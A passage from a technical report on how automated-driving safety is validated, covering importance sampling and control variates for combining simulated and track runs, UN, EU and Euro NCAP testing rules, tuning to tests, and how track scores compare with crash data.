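*P* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *wₙcₙ*) / *n*, with *wᵢ* = *pᵢ* / *qᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, *pᵢ* is the probability of that case on the road, and *qᵢ* is its probability in the test.

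Suppose 1% of cut-ins are dangerously close, and the car crashes in 10% of those and in none of the others. Its true crash rate is then 0.1% of cut-ins. The table compares 1,000 ordinary runs with 1,000 runs in which half the cut-ins are dangerous.

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | 10 | 500 |
| Expected crashes | 1 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 |
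| Expected estimate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standard error | 0.1% | 0.014% |

Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 runs to reach the same precision. The formula works for physical runs as well as simulated ones. At 36 runs a day, a track crew would need four years for 53,000 runs and 28 days for 1,000.

The weights come from the team's model of traffic, so they can't correct errors in that model. If 2% of real cut-ins are dangerously close, the true crash rate is 0.2%, but the test would still produce about 50 crashes and the team would still report 0.1% with a small standard error.

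An unexpected weakness also makes the estimate unstable. Each of the 500 easy cut-ins has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the test leaves out a type of case, the estimate omits every crash that cases of that type would cause.

In principle, a team could apply the same weights to road tests on deliberately difficult routes. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had done so, and they doubt that anyone can yet model how often each combination of route layout, weather and traffic occurs.

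### Mcity's crash rate for Autoware

Liu and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often Autoware would crash in simulated city traffic at Mcity. At each moment, their software looks for the virtual car most likely to cause a collision. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would make each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash. It then makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the other cars drive normally. To weight a lap, the software divides the natural probability of the cars' manoeuvres at each moment by the adjusted probability, then multiplies these ratios together.

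After about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing on several cloud servers, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. The comparable rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often.

The team checked the traffic model by simulating human drivers alone. They crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the rate in Michigan records for 2016 to 2021. The simulated drivers crash because they sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle. The team adjusted how often this happens to match the mix of crashes in real records, so the agreement is partly built in. The check also doesn't test how people would behave around an automated car.

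As in the track laps, the test bypassed perception, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by missed or misplaced objects. The comparison is also likely to err in the other direction, because crash records probably miss many minor bumps, while the simulator counts contacts below 5 mph. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Autoware would still be 100 times worse than a human driver. For a system close to the human rate, much smaller errors could change the result of the comparison.

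Autoware was also an easy case for the method. At its crash rate, 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 100 crashes, enough for a fair estimate without weighting. A system as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce as many, so importance sampling would matter far more. It would also be harder to direct toward likely crashes, because the testing software estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead of the system under test. If the system has weaknesses that people don't have, the test may rarely trigger them.

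Apart from the crash rate, the laps also revealed a fault in Autoware. When another car edged into a small roundabout, the software sometimes planned a new path around it and then got stuck. The team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

### Control variates

Simulation can also make an estimate from real runs more precise. The average result of 30 track runs depends partly on whether the team happened to draw easy or hard cases. The team can use a simulator to estimate how easy those cases were and correct the average accordingly. Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate.

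The team needs *n* paired cases, each with a real result *F* and a simulated result *G*, and *k* further cases that it runs only in simulation. The estimate is

*M* = (average of *F* − *βG* over the *n* pairs) + (average of *βG* over the *k* extra cases),

where *β* sets how strongly to correct.

Suppose a car's closest distance to the dummy averages 2.0 metres in 30 track runs. In simulation, the same 30 cases average 2.6 metres, and 3,000 further cases average 2.3 metres. The 30 cases were easier than usual, so the track average is probably too high. With *β* = 0.8, the corrected estimate is 2.0 − 0.8 × (2.6 − 2.3) = 1.76 metres. If the simulator overstated every distance by another metre, both simulated averages would rise by a metre and the estimate would stay the same.

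With the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*M*) = (Var(*F*) / *n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If simulation is plentiful, *k* / (*k* + *n*) is close to 1. A correlation of 0.9 then multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This is a fall of 81%, so each real run is worth about five. The 30 track runs, less than a day's work, give the precision of 158. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by only 25%. The constant errors that a correlation hides do no harm here, since the real runs correct them.

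### Sim2Val and its successors

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on real driving. The researchers, mostly from NVIDIA, had recordings of 138 drives through intersections and 75 on curvy roads. They ran the same driving software on each drive in a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scene, and added 781 intersection drives and 423 curvy-road drives in simulation only. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre.

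The variance fell by 69.5% to 82.9%. For the closest distance at intersections, the standard error dropped from 1.02 to 0.42 metres, and the team calculated that matching this without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995, probably in part because the simulator rebuilds each scene from the recording of the real drive. With 781 extra simulated runs, even a perfect simulator could have cut the variance by only 85%, so more simulated runs would have helped more than a better simulator.

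The method helps little when simulated results correlate weakly with real ones. Luo's team also tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, using 200 paired trials and 400 simulated ones. The correlation was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left fewer pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

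*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a similar correction to robots that handle objects. This correction also needs paired trials, which can be hard to obtain because a simulator can't always reproduce the exact starting conditions of a real run.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for pairs. It trains a neural network to predict the real result from a description of the scene, using any related data available, such as results from older software or another country. It averages the network's predictions over many scenes from the place where the car will drive, then corrects that average with real results kept out of the training. Bad training data make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

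After every software change, track teams must restart their count of clean runs, because results from the old version can't count as evidence about the new one. Those results could still help by training the predictor. In one test, with 200 results for a new driving policy and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions, the variance fell by 38.4%, about as much as if there had been 1.6 times as many runs of the new policy. In another, American results helped estimate a policy's path error in Germany, and the variance fell by 15 to 20%. Both tests used recorded drives or simulation as stand-ins for real runs of the policy, so they don't show how much a track team would gain.

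Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, argue that importance sampling and correction methods both depend on a simulator that is close to reality. That claim is too strong for control variates, which still work when the simulator's error is constant. Their alternative runs a set of deliberately varied simulators and gives a real trial more weight when the simulators confidently predict whether its result will be above or below the average so far. Unequal weights can bias the estimate, and they prove that the method beats a plain average only if the reduction in variance exceeds the square of that bias. They tested it on walking robots and a robot arm, not on cars.

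### Where the correlation breaks down

A correlation measured over ordinary drives may not hold in dangerous ones. The variance reported for the 138 intersection drives implies that the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. A simulator with a typical error of 1.2 metres would have a correlation of 0.995, the value the team found. Among drives in which the cars come within 2 metres of each other, the same error would give a correlation of only about 0.43. Plentiful simulation would then reduce the variance of the combined estimate by 19% instead of 99%.

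Luo and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they used a low-compute simulation to predict the results of a more detailed one. The correlation was 0.79 for the average path error near long vehicles, but 0.43 for whether a car at an intersection came within one second of a collision. Few studies compare real and simulated driving on such measures. Only three of the 235 that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed report safety distances or near misses.

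Control variates are even harder to use with pass/fail results. Suppose a car fails 2% of cases on the track and 2% in simulation, but only half of the failures are in the same cases. The results match in 98% of cases, yet the correlation is 0.49 and the variance falls by at most 24%. If the car passes all 30 track runs, the track results don't vary, so their correlation with simulation can't be estimated. The formula then wrongly gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. The 3/*n* bound of about 10% still applies, and control variates can't tighten it.

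Control variates also require the team to draw its real cases at random from the conditions it wants to describe, while track teams usually pick difficult ones. Luo and colleagues suggest treating this selection as importance sampling and weighting the results accordingly. According to *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), which had already combined the two techniques, the best correction is hard to estimate when a scenario has many parameters. The combined method also requires an estimate of how often each case occurs on the road, so an error in the traffic model would distort its results too.

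## What regulators and consumer test programmes accept as evidence

A manufacturer usually controls the traffic model, the simulator and the choice of cases behind its own safety figures. Approval authorities therefore ask for several kinds of evidence, and they run or watch some of the tests themselves.

The common framework comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that writes vehicle rules for much of the world. In 2021 the forum presented a method that combines five kinds of evidence, which it calls pillars.

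| Pillar | What it is meant to show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual tests | The system copes with many variations of each scenario | Errors that the simulator shares with every run |
| Track tests | The real car handles selected cases with its own sensors and brakes | Cases that nobody selected |
| Road tests | The car copes with ordinary traffic and obeys local rules | Rare dangerous events |
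| Audit | The manufacturer looks for hazards systematically and can justify its safety claims | Differences between the documents and the car |
| Monitoring in service | The system stays as safe in use as the approval assumed | Anything that has not yet happened on the road |

### Track tests for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature that steers and controls speed on motorways until it asks the driver to take over. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021), and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

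The UNECE text has one annex for track tests, with guidance on how difficult to make them, and another for tests on public roads. On the track, the car has to keep its lane, stop for an obstacle, follow a car that brakes, respond to a cut-in, and avoid a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves away.

For the cut-in, the original regulation draws a line between collisions the system must avoid and those it may not be able to. The system must avoid a slower car moving into its lane if the time to collision is longer than

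*T* = *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second and *T* is in seconds. This is the braking formula from the motorway cut-in again, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, *T* is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres.

No system in the earlier examples reacts in 0.35 seconds, but that time is counted from when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking, and the rule applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. A system that responds to the first sideways movement therefore has at least 1.07 seconds. If it took 1.3 seconds, it would have to brake at 8.3 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt but not on a damp track. A system that waits for the other car to cross the line would hit that car.

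### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two rules for automated driving systems in general, with the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the global regulation passed by consensus, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. A UNECE official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. As of December 2026, manufacturers therefore can't get approval under Regulation 185.

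Manufacturers will have to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, run an audited safety management system, and monitor their vehicles after sale. They will also have to write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A Japanese official who presented the drafts in March said they rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

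The role of track tests is less certain in the new rules than in Regulation 157. A June 2026 amendment makes the detailed clauses on track testing apply "when confirmatory track testing is conducted or required" (GlobalAutoRegs). This seems to let an assessor rely on the manufacturer's own track results. The same amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain they use.

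The British representative told Switzerland, which had raised the question, that the competence requirements in Regulation 185 apply only to the authority granting the approval. The other countries in the 1958 agreement accept that approval without further checks, so one lenient authority could give a vehicle access to many markets. The forum's working party is drafting a guidance document so that authorities apply the rules in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists it for review in September 2026.

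Reactions to the UN regulations on automated driving systems differed mostly in emphasis. The associations of car makers and parts suppliers welcomed a safety-case approach that leaves room for new designs. The motoring federation FIA supported the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

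Simulation may also become more widely accepted under older UN rules. In the second half of 2026, experts held a workshop on accepting virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones, and the UK and the European Commission proposed an approach based on Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs).

### The EU's minimum set of physical tests

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. Manufacturers have to show that the system is no riskier than manually driven vehicles in comparable service, overall and in each relevant scenario.

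The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indication of the overall safety level. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 mph. A manufacturer can't do this before approval, so it has to support its claim by combining track results, simulation and traffic data.

The approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must run or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and simulation can't replace them. On the track, these tests cover

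- keeping and changing lanes
- stopping for cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, cyclists and objects such as a fallen bicycle
- following a car that brakes at 6 m/s² or more
- cut-ins, including some in which no system could avoid the collision
- driving over harmless objects, such as a manhole lid, without braking harder than 5 m/s².

The manhole test is one of the few track tests for unnecessary braking. Testers check how the vehicle handles junctions, national traffic rules and parking on the road instead. Testers also disable or falsify the signals of individual components to check that the vehicle stops safely.

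The manufacturer declares the limits of its system. The authority then chooses the test speeds, target types and offsets, and can add scenarios from the operational design domain. For untested conditions, the manufacturer has to convince the authority by other means, such as simulation, that the vehicle stays under control.

### When a simulation toolchain is credible

The 2022 regulation sets out how the authority decides whether to trust a manufacturer's simulations. The authority assesses what the toolchain can do, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are adequately trained, and whether it suits the system being approved and the roads it will use. The assessment defines an envelope, the range of conditions within which simulated results may support the approval.

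The manufacturer has to document the work in a simulation handbook. The manufacturer first describes the toolchain, its assumptions and its known limitations, and records which version produced which result. It then verifies the software by checking that the program solves its equations correctly and doesn't behave oddly for unusual inputs. Next, engineers run a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to find the ones that matter most. In the motorway cut-in, the brake delay would rank near the top and the other car's colour probably near the bottom, unless the simulation includes cameras.

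Engineers validate a simulation by comparing it with physical tests, either one part at a time, such as the tyres or the radar model, or as a whole system. They may compare detection rates, speeds and positions over time, or the moment when braking starts. They then estimate how uncertain each input is and work out how uncertain that makes the result. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

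Suppose track measurements put the brake delay at 1.3 seconds, give or take 0.2. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the smallest manageable gap, which could be as large as 23.3 metres instead of 21.3. A cautious manufacturer would count simulated passes only for gaps above 23.3 metres and test smaller gaps on the track.

The regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulation and track results. The manufacturer chooses and justifies the measures and thresholds, and the authority reviews the justification and may run its own physical tests. This flexibility suits a rule that has to cover everything from parking to motorway driving, but it means that two manufacturers could meet very different standards. A poorly chosen measure, such as correlation alone, could also hide the large errors found in matched runs. The authority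 has even less say over staff competence, because it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team with its own.

The validation scenarios must be sufficient to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in scenarios outside them, which looks hard to achieve. In Wagner and colleagues' cut-in, the simulated car changed lanes while the real one only braked, so a team can't assume that simulation will match reality even in a single replayed drive. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since written technical guidance on the credibility assessment, in an appendix to a longer document (JRC).

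### What changed in the EU in 2026

Until March 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the end of that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 km/h. The rule took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The limit still applies to robotaxis and shuttles.

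Valet parking has its own list of tests. The car must avoid every collision with anything on its path, whereas the general rules accept that some collisions are unavoidable. This is reasonable at 30 km/h, since a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 5.8 metres once its brakes act. Testers place an object on ramps, behind curves and just past the foot of a slope, where sensors are most likely to miss it. They also place hard-to-detect objects, such as ones with little contrast to the floor, at random points on the car's route.

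Many of these tests use the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a system that can't detect a toddler could pass those tests with a larger dummy, unless the authority objects to the specification when it reviews the safety case.

### Track tests before road trials and before sale

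| | Before trials on public roads | Before sale |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Member states set the rules | The authority runs or witnesses track and road tests |
| United Kingdom | A government code asks developers to test on closed roads or tracks first | Type approval, with a separate authorisation for self-driving planned |
| United States | States set the rules | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal track test exists for automated driving systems |
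| China | An independent test body has to report on closed-course tests | A mandatory national standard is in preparation |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve models before sale, though it can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether software can handle another vehicle cutting in. Some states fill part of this gap. Before issuing a road-testing permit, California has required manufacturers to certify that they have tested the vehicles under controlled conditions close to those on the road. The state doesn't prescribe the scenarios or observe the tests.

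The vote for the global regulation doesn't by itself change this, because a country that votes for one has to consider adopting it but may decide not to. American officials said in January 2026 that they would publish the draft for public comment. For now, most American track evidence stays with the companies that produce it, which makes outside tests such as Mcity's runs with the Tesla unusually valuable.

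China relies more on prescribed tests. Under trial rules that three ministries issued in 2021, a developer has to test its vehicle on a closed site before it drives on public roads, and an independent body has to check its automated functions. For vehicles that will be sold, the ministry of industry is preparing a mandatory standard that builds on the global regulation, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the standard's text was complete in June and awaiting approval, and that it adds standardised test scenarios to the UN's pillars. Standard scenarios make it easier to compare manufacturers, but manufacturers can also prepare for them more easily.

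The UK accepts UN approvals and helped write the new rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step, in which the government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, judged against a careful and competent human driver. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027. The code of practice for trials recommends testing on closed roads first, but this is not a permit condition.

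### How simulated results count at Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP can't keep a car off the market, but its star ratings influence buyers. Its crash avoidance tests cover driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. Euro NCAP has gone further than the EU regulation in setting numerical criteria for how closely a simulation must match track tests.

Each scenario is a grid of test cases. For a pedestrian crossing from the near side, one axis is the car's speed, from 10 to 60 km/h, and the other is the point on the car's front where the pedestrian would be hit. The manufacturer predicts the car's result in every cell. Since January 2026 it can base the predictions on simulation, under the procedure in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). It works like this:

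1. The manufacturer shows that its simulator matches its own track tests, mainly at the corners of the grid.
2. It simulates the grid and submits its predictions.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, and the manufacturer hands over its simulated data for them.
4. Euro NCAP runs those cells on the track and compares the two.

For a stationary or slower car ahead, the simulation and the track run may differ by at most 0.2 seconds in when braking starts, 1 metre in the distance left when the car stops and 1 m/s in the speed of any impact. Euro NCAP marked these limits as provisional. If fewer than 75% of the track runs in a group of scenarios meet the criteria, the simulations for that group don't count.

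The impact limit is the strictest of these when the car only just fails, which is where a simulator most needs checking. If the simulated car stops half a metre short of the target and the real one hits it at 1.5 m/s, the comparison fails, although the real car needed only about 14 centimetres more to stop.

The procedure is looser for the harder cases, which Euro NCAP calls the extended range. The only measure there is a score for how closely the simulated and real braking curves agree, and the software shifts the simulated curve in time so that both cars start braking together before it computes the score. A simulation in which the car brakes 0.3 seconds too early could therefore still score well. The track run might expose the error if the real car did worse than its manufacturer had predicted.

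The 75% rule also lets some poor simulators through. If Euro NCAP made eight runs in a group, at least six would have to match. A simulator that matches the track 60% of the time would pass about 32% of the time, compared with 96% for one that matches 90% of the time. A manufacturer whose data fail may simulate again. The procedure doesn't require fresh cells for the second comparison, so Euro NCAP may judge the simulator on runs that the manufacturer has already used to tune it.

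Manufacturers may also assume perfect perception, meaning that the simulated car recognises every object within its sensors' field of view. Such simulations test the decision to brake and the braking itself, but track tests are still needed to check whether the cameras and radar recognise a pedestrian.

### Tuning to the test

When a test is published, developers know exactly what to prepare for. Car makers have exploited this before, most notoriously Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected the laboratory emissions test and switched to cleaner settings. Even without deceit, engineers who improve a crash avoidance system until it passes may improve it only for the cases in the protocol. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, acknowledges that systems optimised for narrow tests can score highly but do worse under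 small, realistic changes. Laboratories had reported inconsistent behaviour after minor deviations from the protocol.

Euro NCAP has expanded its scenario with a braking car ahead from four cases to as many as 77 cells, made up of eleven speed combinations and seven impact points. Nobody could run all of them for every new car, so choosing the cells at random matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a manufacturer predicts success in all 77 cells, but the car would fail in eight. Five random runs have a 43% chance of including at least one of those eight, and ten runs have a 69% chance. If the manufacturer knew in advance which cells would be tested, the chance of finding a failure would be close to zero.

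Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) also lists variations that a laboratory may add to a standard case, such as a dark SUV parked beyond the pedestrian's path, a lamppost, a row of bollards, or the headlights of an oncoming car at night. In one variation the pedestrian starts 3 metres from the point of impact instead of 4. At a walking speed of 5 km/h, this shortens the walk by about 0.7 seconds, in which time a car at 40 km/h covers 8 metres.

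For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one of the variations that affect the decision to brake and applies it to the track runs. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that variation, and Euro NCAP carries out the remaining runs without the variation. About 80% of the points in a category come from the standard range, 10% from the extended range and 10% from the variations, so a car that failed every variation could still earn about 90% of the points.

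The list of variations is also public, including the spacing of the bollards. A developer can tune a system to the whole grid and the whole list, but a system that handles all of that has learned something close to what the programme is meant to reward. Training on the dummies is a harder problem to solve, because the target looks the same in new cells and new surroundings.

Under the EU regulation, the authority's choice of parameters serves the same purpose as Euro NCAP's random cells, and the authority can ask for scenarios that are on no published list. In the audit, assessors examine how the manufacturer selected its scenarios and spot-check whether the safety argument matches the system's functions. They could ask what share of the training images shows test dummies, which no track run would reveal. But they work largely from documents the manufacturer wrote, and its safety management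 certificate can last three years before renewal.

Reports on how vehicles perform in traffic provide a check that doesn't depend on which tests were chosen. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay, and some other problems, such as driving outside the operational design domain, within a month. Once a year they must also show that performance in traffic is consistent with the pre-sale assessment, which should eventually reveal a system that performed well only on the track.

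A small fleet can take a long time to show from its driving record that it meets the EU's indicative level for fatal accidents. If 1,500 vehicles, the yearly limit for one type, each drive 2,000 hours in a year without causing a death, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of one death per million hours, which is ten times the EU level.

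## Which safety claims track results support

A new type of automated vehicle has almost no driving record when it goes on sale, and a small fleet needs years to build one. Until then, the maker's safety case rests partly on track tests, which are good evidence for only some of its claims.

| Claim | Support from track runs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Braking and steering performance | Strong | Holds for that surface, load and set of tyres |
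| Total reaction delay | Strong | May be longer in busy traffic |
| Detection of known objects | Strong | Holds for similar objects in similar light |
| Safe stop after a fault | Strong | Covers only the faults that testers staged |
| Pass or fail in a defined scenario | Strong | Covers only the cases driven and close neighbours |
| Behaviour in bad weather | Weak | Testers can reproduce little of it |
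| Interaction with people | Weak | Staff and dummies follow a plan |
| Crash rate | None alone | Needs road data on how often each scenario occurs |
| Unlisted situations | None alone | Nobody stages a case that nobody has thought of |
| Performance after a software update | None alone | The new version needs its own runs |

### Claims with strong support

Braking and delay are the easiest to measure, even on a production car whose software testers can't access. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* draws on 5,894 test runs by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, in which 212 vehicles approached an adult pedestrian dummy. The researchers computed how close each car was to a collision when it warned the driver and when it braked, and how hard it slowed. They left out runs in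 which the brakes never came on, so the results describe how the cars brake when they respond, not how often they fail to brake.

Such measurements hold for the road surface where they were made. In *Study on Performance Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Emergency Braking System*, a Tesla Model Y avoided collisions on dry pavement at speeds up to 35 km/h, and a Volvo S90 did so at speeds up to 45 km/h. Both speeds would probably be lower on a wet road.

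Soft targets are fair substitutes for the objects they imitate. *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2023) describes tests in which IIHS and the Canadian transport ministry drove five car models towards real vehicles and soft targets at 31 to 44 mph. The cars warned of a collision with the standard dummy car in about nine runs out of ten, and did about as well with a real saloon, SUV and pick-up. They warned in fewer than eight runs out of ten for a school bus, a fire engine and a lorry, and in about seven out of ten for two dummy motorcycles. A pass with the dummy car is therefore reasonable evidence of how a system responds to cars and pick-ups, but not to a school bus.

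The dummy's clothing can also affect pedestrian braking. When the American motoring organisation AAA repeated its 2019 night tests in 2025, it found that braking had generally improved but still varied from car to car, particularly at night and when the dummy wore the high-visibility clothing that road workers use.

Fault tests work well because a disconnected radar is the same event on a track as on a road. If the car requests a takeover or parks as designed, the tester has good evidence of how it handles that fault. It is harder to test whether the car can choose a safe place to stop among moving traffic, or recognise that something has gone wrong when no component has failed.

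### Claims with weak support or none

Sprinklers, as at CARISSMA, reproduce only part of what rain does to sensors. Track tests give weak evidence about interaction with people because the staff drivers know the plan. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's test-track crew practises each scenario with only one participant moving at a time and marks the last point at which the automated car can brake. The other participants shouldn't cross a line beyond that point. Afterwards, Waymo's engineers often make the encounter dangerous by changing positions or speeds in a simulation built from the recorded sensor data.

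A software update can change a vehicle's behaviour in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than its predecessor, which had braked lightly and passed close to them. The new version collided more often in one group of simulated scenarios, although it still met Waymo's criteria and drove more cautiously. Track runs of the old version would not have predicted either change.

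### Track scores and crash data

The best check on a track test is whether the cars that do well on it crash less. Most of this evidence is about automatic emergency braking, which has been on the market long enough to affect crash records.

IIHS compared more than 160,000 police-reported rear-end crashes in 18 US states, involving cars with and without front crash prevention. Cars with it hit other passenger vehicles 53% less often, motorcycles 41% less often and larger trucks 38% less often. In the track tests, which used newer models, the systems also recognised cars more easily than trucks or motorcycles. The results agree only roughly, since the systems performed worst with motorcycles on the track and, by a small margin, with trucks on the road. The track tests also counted warnings, while the road figures include the effects of the brakes and the driver's actions.

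An earlier project pooled crash data from five European countries and Australia to study emergency braking at low speeds. According to *Validating Vehicle Safety Using Meta-Analysis*, the researchers used induced exposure, which estimates how much each group of cars is on the road from crashes that the system shouldn't affect. CarAdvice's *AEB slashes rear-end collisions by almost 40 per cent, NCAP study finds* reports 38% fewer rear-end crashes.

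These studies compare cars that have a system with cars that don't. They confirm that the technology works, but they don't show that equipped cars with higher track scores crash less than those with lower scores. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that its original test used speeds of 12 and 25 mph and a dummy car in the middle of the lane, and that by the end of 2022 every car tested earned the top rating. That test therefore couldn't have shown whether higher scores meant fewer crashes among recent cars.

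The replacement test runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. When IIHS first applied it to ten small SUVs, one was rated good and four were rated poor. Later models did better, but some of the improvement may come from tuning to the test. Only crash data can show how much of the improvement carries over to the road.

A track score can mislead about conditions outside the test, such as night driving. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* reports that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but the benefit disappeared at night on roads without streetlights. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) adds that the reduction was about a third on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less and zero on roads with limits of 50 mph or more.

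IIHS then ran the track test at night. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating. Twelve did badly, and eight of those had high daylight ratings. A night test could have found the weakness years earlier, but testers needed crash records to know where to look.

Insurers would like to go further and convert track results into expected claims. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024), in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, describe an eight-month campaign that the insurer Swiss Re ran with 13 vehicles at a German proving ground. They chose scenarios by how often each type of crash occurs and how severe it is, then scored each car *x* as

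*F* = 1 − *P*(crash, car *x*) / *P*(crash, car without assistance).

The score is based on the assumptions that every car is equally likely to get into each dangerous scenario and that a car without assistance always crashes in it. A Swiss Re model then estimates how much each system reduces the chance of a crash, and each scenario is weighted by its importance in accident data.

The score is a prediction that depends on several choices. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the step from track behaviour to crash probability. If a car didn't react in daylight, the team counted the corresponding night test as failed without running it. Every scenario also ends in a collision unless the car acts, so a car that brakes needlessly isn't penalised. This matters for the main result, that a prototype with only a lidar at the front beat the 12 production cars in most scenarios. Unlike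 a prototype, production cars have to limit needless braking to avoid annoying their owners. The lidar maker Luminar paid for the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo's programme tests a full driving system on a much larger scale. The tests cover urgent conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

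Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching when the conflict begins. The model's reaction time comes from recordings of real drivers. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best outcome, an advantage no human driver has. In reconstructed fatal crashes, the model reduced serious-injury risk by 84% when someone else had started the conflict. Within each group of similar scenarios, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. The model reacts faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests harder to pass.

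Before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo assembled more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. The software met the criteria in all 35 groups. Waymo scored every scenario in simulation, though much of the sensor data came from track recordings. To represent computing delay, the simulator set each program's running time to its 95th percentile in the real car.

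Waymo also reran about 70 scenarios, 0.5% of the set, on the track with the same software. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track, and in most cases the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment. Both rules favour a simulator that overstates collision risk over one that understates it.

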